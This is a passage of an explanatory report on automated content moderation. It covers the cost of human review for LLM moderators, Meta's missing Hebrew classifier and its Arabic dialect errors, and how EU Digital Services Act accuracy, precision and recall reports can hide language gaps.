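Review can also cost more than the errors it prevents. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) prompted language models to moderate content and let them answer "inconclusive" when evidence was missing or the policy was unclear. The models used this explicit form of abstention in fewer than 5% of cases, so the team trained a small model to predict the moderating models' errors from their answers and several measures of confidence. The next table compares the estimated cost of three approaches in two of the team's tests.

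| Approach | GPT-4o mini, English texts | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, videos in 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every verdict | $127 | $42 |
| Review when the judge's top probability is low | $138 | $80 |
| Review when the trained model predicts an error | $38 | $45 |

In both tests, using the judge's own probability to choose cases for review cost more than having no review. The trained model saved a lot on the English texts, but on the videos it cost slightly more than having no review. Bachar and colleagues didn't report results for each language. They also assumed that a review costs 64% as much as an error, and based the cost of an error on lost customers. An operator screening for weapons instructions would put a much higher cost on a missed case, which would justify more reviews.

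Their calculation also assumes that reviewers are always right. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) dropped that assumption in a simulation with environmental data, where the model was 92.7% accurate without review. Sending doubtful cases to reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised accuracy to 93.6%, but using reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. An operator who sends Tamil posts to review therefore needs people who read Tamil well, because a reviewer working from a poor translation could make the results worse.

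## What records from social media platforms show

In laboratory tests, every guard has to return a verdict, but a social media platform may have no classifier for a language. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, explains in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) that automated classifiers decide which posts a platform leaves up, takes down or sends to human reviewers. A hateful post in a language without a classifier gets no score, so it usually stays up unless a user reports it.

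The missing classifier also distorts the platform's statistics. Suppose people write 1,000 hateful posts in each of two languages, and users report a quarter of the posts that no classifier removes. In the first language, a classifier removes 800 posts, and the platform removes 50 more after users report them. In the second, which has no classifier, the platform removes only the 250 that users report. Someone comparing the totals of 850 and 250 might conclude that the second language has less than a third as much hate speech.

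### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

Something similar happened on Meta's platforms during the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021. The Oversight Board asked for an independent examination of whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, and Meta hired the consultancy BSR to do it. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, reviewed individual cases and had access to internal data. It published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* in September 2022.

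| BSR's findings | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for hostile speech | Yes | No |
| Rate at which Meta itself detected possible violations | Significantly higher | Lower |
| Content wrongly removed | More, per user | Some cases |
| Violating content left up | Some cases | More |

According to BSR, more violating Hebrew content stayed up largely because Meta had no classifier for it and because Hebrew-speaking employees and contract moderators had left in the weeks before the crisis. The review doesn't separate the effects of these two causes. Cases also rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language to handle them.

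Meta's content rules also contributed to the gap in detection rates. Its rules against praising or supporting terrorist organisations reflect US law and cover Hamas, which governed Gaza, so they affect much more political speech in Arabic than in Hebrew. The detection rates would probably have differed even with equally good classifiers for both languages.

BSR couldn't calculate how much violating Hebrew content Meta missed, because Meta didn't specifically measure what it failed to remove and had no data on how common violations were in each country. The review does show that a layer was missing and that violating posts stayed up. It doesn't describe how Meta combines its classifiers' scores, so it provides no evidence about fixed weights.

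Meta went into the crisis without a working Hebrew classifier, even though its staff could have found the gap by checking a list of classifiers. A classifier that silently abstained by returning 0.03 for every Hebrew post should be harder to notice, because it would appear to be working.

Meta had classifiers for Arabic, but BSR judged that they were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, which is less common than others. The classifiers had also learned from the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom may not have understood the dialect. A rule layer also made errors. A worker at one of Meta's contractors took terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it for posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem.

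### What happened to the Hebrew classifier

BSR recommended that Meta continue working on Hebrew classifiers. In its response that month, Meta (2022) announced that it had launched one. It added that accurate classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages because training them takes large amounts of text. A year later, Meta (2023) marked the recommendation "Complete", which also meant that it would give no further updates. Neither document includes figures on how well the classifier worked.

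Weeks later, after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) reported that Meta's automated tools struggled with Palestinian Arabic and in some cases lacked enough Hebrew data to work well. Meta had already reported its work on a Hebrew classifier as complete. But according to Shtaya (2023), in *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism*, Meta admitted internally that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data.

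Meta responded to the surge by lowering its threshold for acting on a comment. Shtaya writes that Meta's systems normally had to be 80% certain that a comment was hostile. Meta reduced this to 40% for Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta said that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules, so it needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere.

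If no classifier was scoring Hebrew comments, lowering the threshold would not have removed any hostile ones, because they had no score to compare with it. In Arabic, each reduction would have caught more hostile comments but also more harmless ones. Meta also uses classifiers that aren't specific to one language, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter*, so some Hebrew comments may still have received a score.

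Ynetnews also reports that the first reduction had good results in Israel. If Meta judged those results by counting the comments its classifiers flagged, it would have missed hostile Hebrew comments that had no score.

Meta (2024) reported that it had increased its moderation resources for Hebrew after the attack, but gave no data on the classifier. In a joint letter, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), 12 civil society organisations called the work on Hebrew classifiers incomplete and asked Meta to publish the classifier's accuracy, precision and recall. In its final update, Meta (2025) did not include these figures, but reported that since November 2024 a new system had been sending Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect.

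In the same update, Meta dropped a plan to track the prevalence of hateful content aimed at particular groups, citing limited resources. Without that measure, a low number of removed antisemitic posts, for example, could mean either that few people wrote them or that Meta detected few of them.

### Gaps in widely spoken languages

A shortage of text may explain the trouble with Hebrew, but it is less convincing for Hindi and Bengali, which are among the world's most widely spoken languages. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) describes leaked internal documents about anti-Muslim hate speech broadcast by a Hindu nationalist group in India. Moderators never flagged it because Facebook lacked moderators who knew the two languages and automated filters that covered them. Statistics on flagged or removed posts would not have included this hate speech,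 and the gap became public through the leak.

According to a 2021 slideshow quoted in New America's *Meta's Missteps*, most of Meta's safety systems were much less effective outside the United States because of a lack of classifiers for languages other than English, "limited localization" and too little human support. These documents are good evidence that the company knew about the gaps in 2021, but weak evidence about its coverage today, because it has since added at least the Hebrew classifier.

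### What the EU requires platforms to publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Hebrew isn't one of them, so the Act doesn't require the figures that are missing for Meta's Hebrew classifier. Since July 2025, these platforms have had to use a common template, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024).

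The template includes accuracy, precision and recall. Of these, only recall shows how much content a system misses. Precision here is the share of removals that were justified, so it doesn't count missed content. Accuracy counts missed content but combines it with every other decision.

The instructions require all three measures "for automatically removed content", which is strange for recall. A platform can calculate precision by checking a sample of the posts it removed, but to calculate recall it also has to look for violating posts among those it left up. Platforms must describe their method, but their recall figures can still mean different things.

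Platforms have to report separately on each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, and these reports could reveal a system that fails in a particular language. But the figures by language leave out posts that break the rules only through images, as well as languages that are widely used in the EU but have no official status there. Euronews (2024) reports that TikTok moderates Arabic and Turkish content in the EU, but EU law doesn't require it to publish accuracy figures for either language.

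### Which content the error rates cover

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines eight platforms' first reports in the new format, which cover July to December 2025. Readers can check what kind of content each platform assessed from the overall figures.

Let *A* be accuracy, *P* precision and *R* recall. For each violating post in the sample, the system makes 1 − *R* misses and *R*/*P* − *R* wrongful removals on average. The share of all decisions that are wrong is 1 − *A*. If all three measures come from the same sample, the share of violating posts in it is therefore

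(1 − *A*) / (1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*)

The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation. The YouTube row covers users' content, since YouTube reported separately on advertisements.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
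| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

On these figures, Facebook's automated systems would miss 480 of every 1,000 violating posts and TikTok's would miss 62, while each would wrongly remove just over 20 harmless posts. TikTok's figures also imply that 96% of the content it assessed broke the rules, which can't be true of ordinary videos on the platform. TikTok may have measured recall on videos that its systems or users had already flagged. If so, a harmful video that neither had flagged could never count as a miss, and the recall figure would be very weak evidence of how much harmful content TikTok catches in a language its classifiers can't process.

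Facebook's figures imply a share of violating content that is plausible for ordinary posts, so its 52% may be closer to the real share of harmful content that its automated systems catch. This is only an inference, because a platform's overall figures may be averages over several systems or samples. Snapchat's precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least about 89% if they came from the same sample, but its reported accuracy is lower. Averaging would explain the mismatch.

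YouTube's figures show how misleading accuracy can be. They imply that about 10,800 of every million items broke the rules, and the automated systems removed 16 of those. A system that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. The very low recall may come from an unusual definition, since YouTube also reported taking almost 30 million moderation actions on users' content on its own initiative in the same period.

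Companies tend to publicise the more flattering measures. TikTok (2025) announced an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, but its accuracy was 91.8% in the next report, which used the EU's template. A change of definition is a more likely explanation than a sudden decline. For the second half of the year, Social Media Today quoted TikTok's figure of 97.6%, which is precision and so doesn't count missed videos.

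Drecksler (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. That percentage covers only videos that TikTok removed.

### Languages missing from the reports

According to Trujillo and colleagues, only Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 official languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest provided neither breakdown. The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which it also describes as reporting by country.

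A breakdown by country can hide a language that a classifier doesn't cover. Suppose 90% of the violating posts in Finland are in Finnish and 10% are in Swedish, the country's other official language. If a classifier catches 90% of the Finnish posts and none of the Swedish ones, recall for Finland is 81%, and a reader can't tell from that figure that the classifier misses every Swedish post. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content. A platform that doesn't track language will also find it hard to notice when a classifier receives text it wasn't built for.

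If a report has no figures for a language, the platform may have no classifier for it, or may not have measured its classifier's accuracy. The platform can explain the missing figures in the template's context column. They would then work like an explicit abstention.

Figures for a language also don't show why a system fails. If recall in Maltese were 20%, the classifier might be giving harmful Maltese posts scores near zero, or it might be scoring them correctly while fixed weights kept the total below the threshold. The template doesn't include the scores or weights that would distinguish these cases. Still, a platform's engineers could use the figures to identify which language to investigate. Checkstep, which sells moderation software, notes that platforms published a second round of reports in August 2026, so researchers can start to follow changes over time.

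The EU also requires platforms to submit individual moderation decisions to a public database, which can be used to check the reports. The two sources often disagree. This table compares how many times each platform acted on its own initiative under its terms and conditions.

| Platform | Actions in its report | Actions in the EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.81 million | 183.87 million |
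| TikTok | 258.69 million | 169.18 million |
| YouTube, users' content | 29.95 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.87 million | None |

X left more than 20 million actions out of the database, so someone who looked only at the database would conclude that X had taken no action under its own rules in six months.
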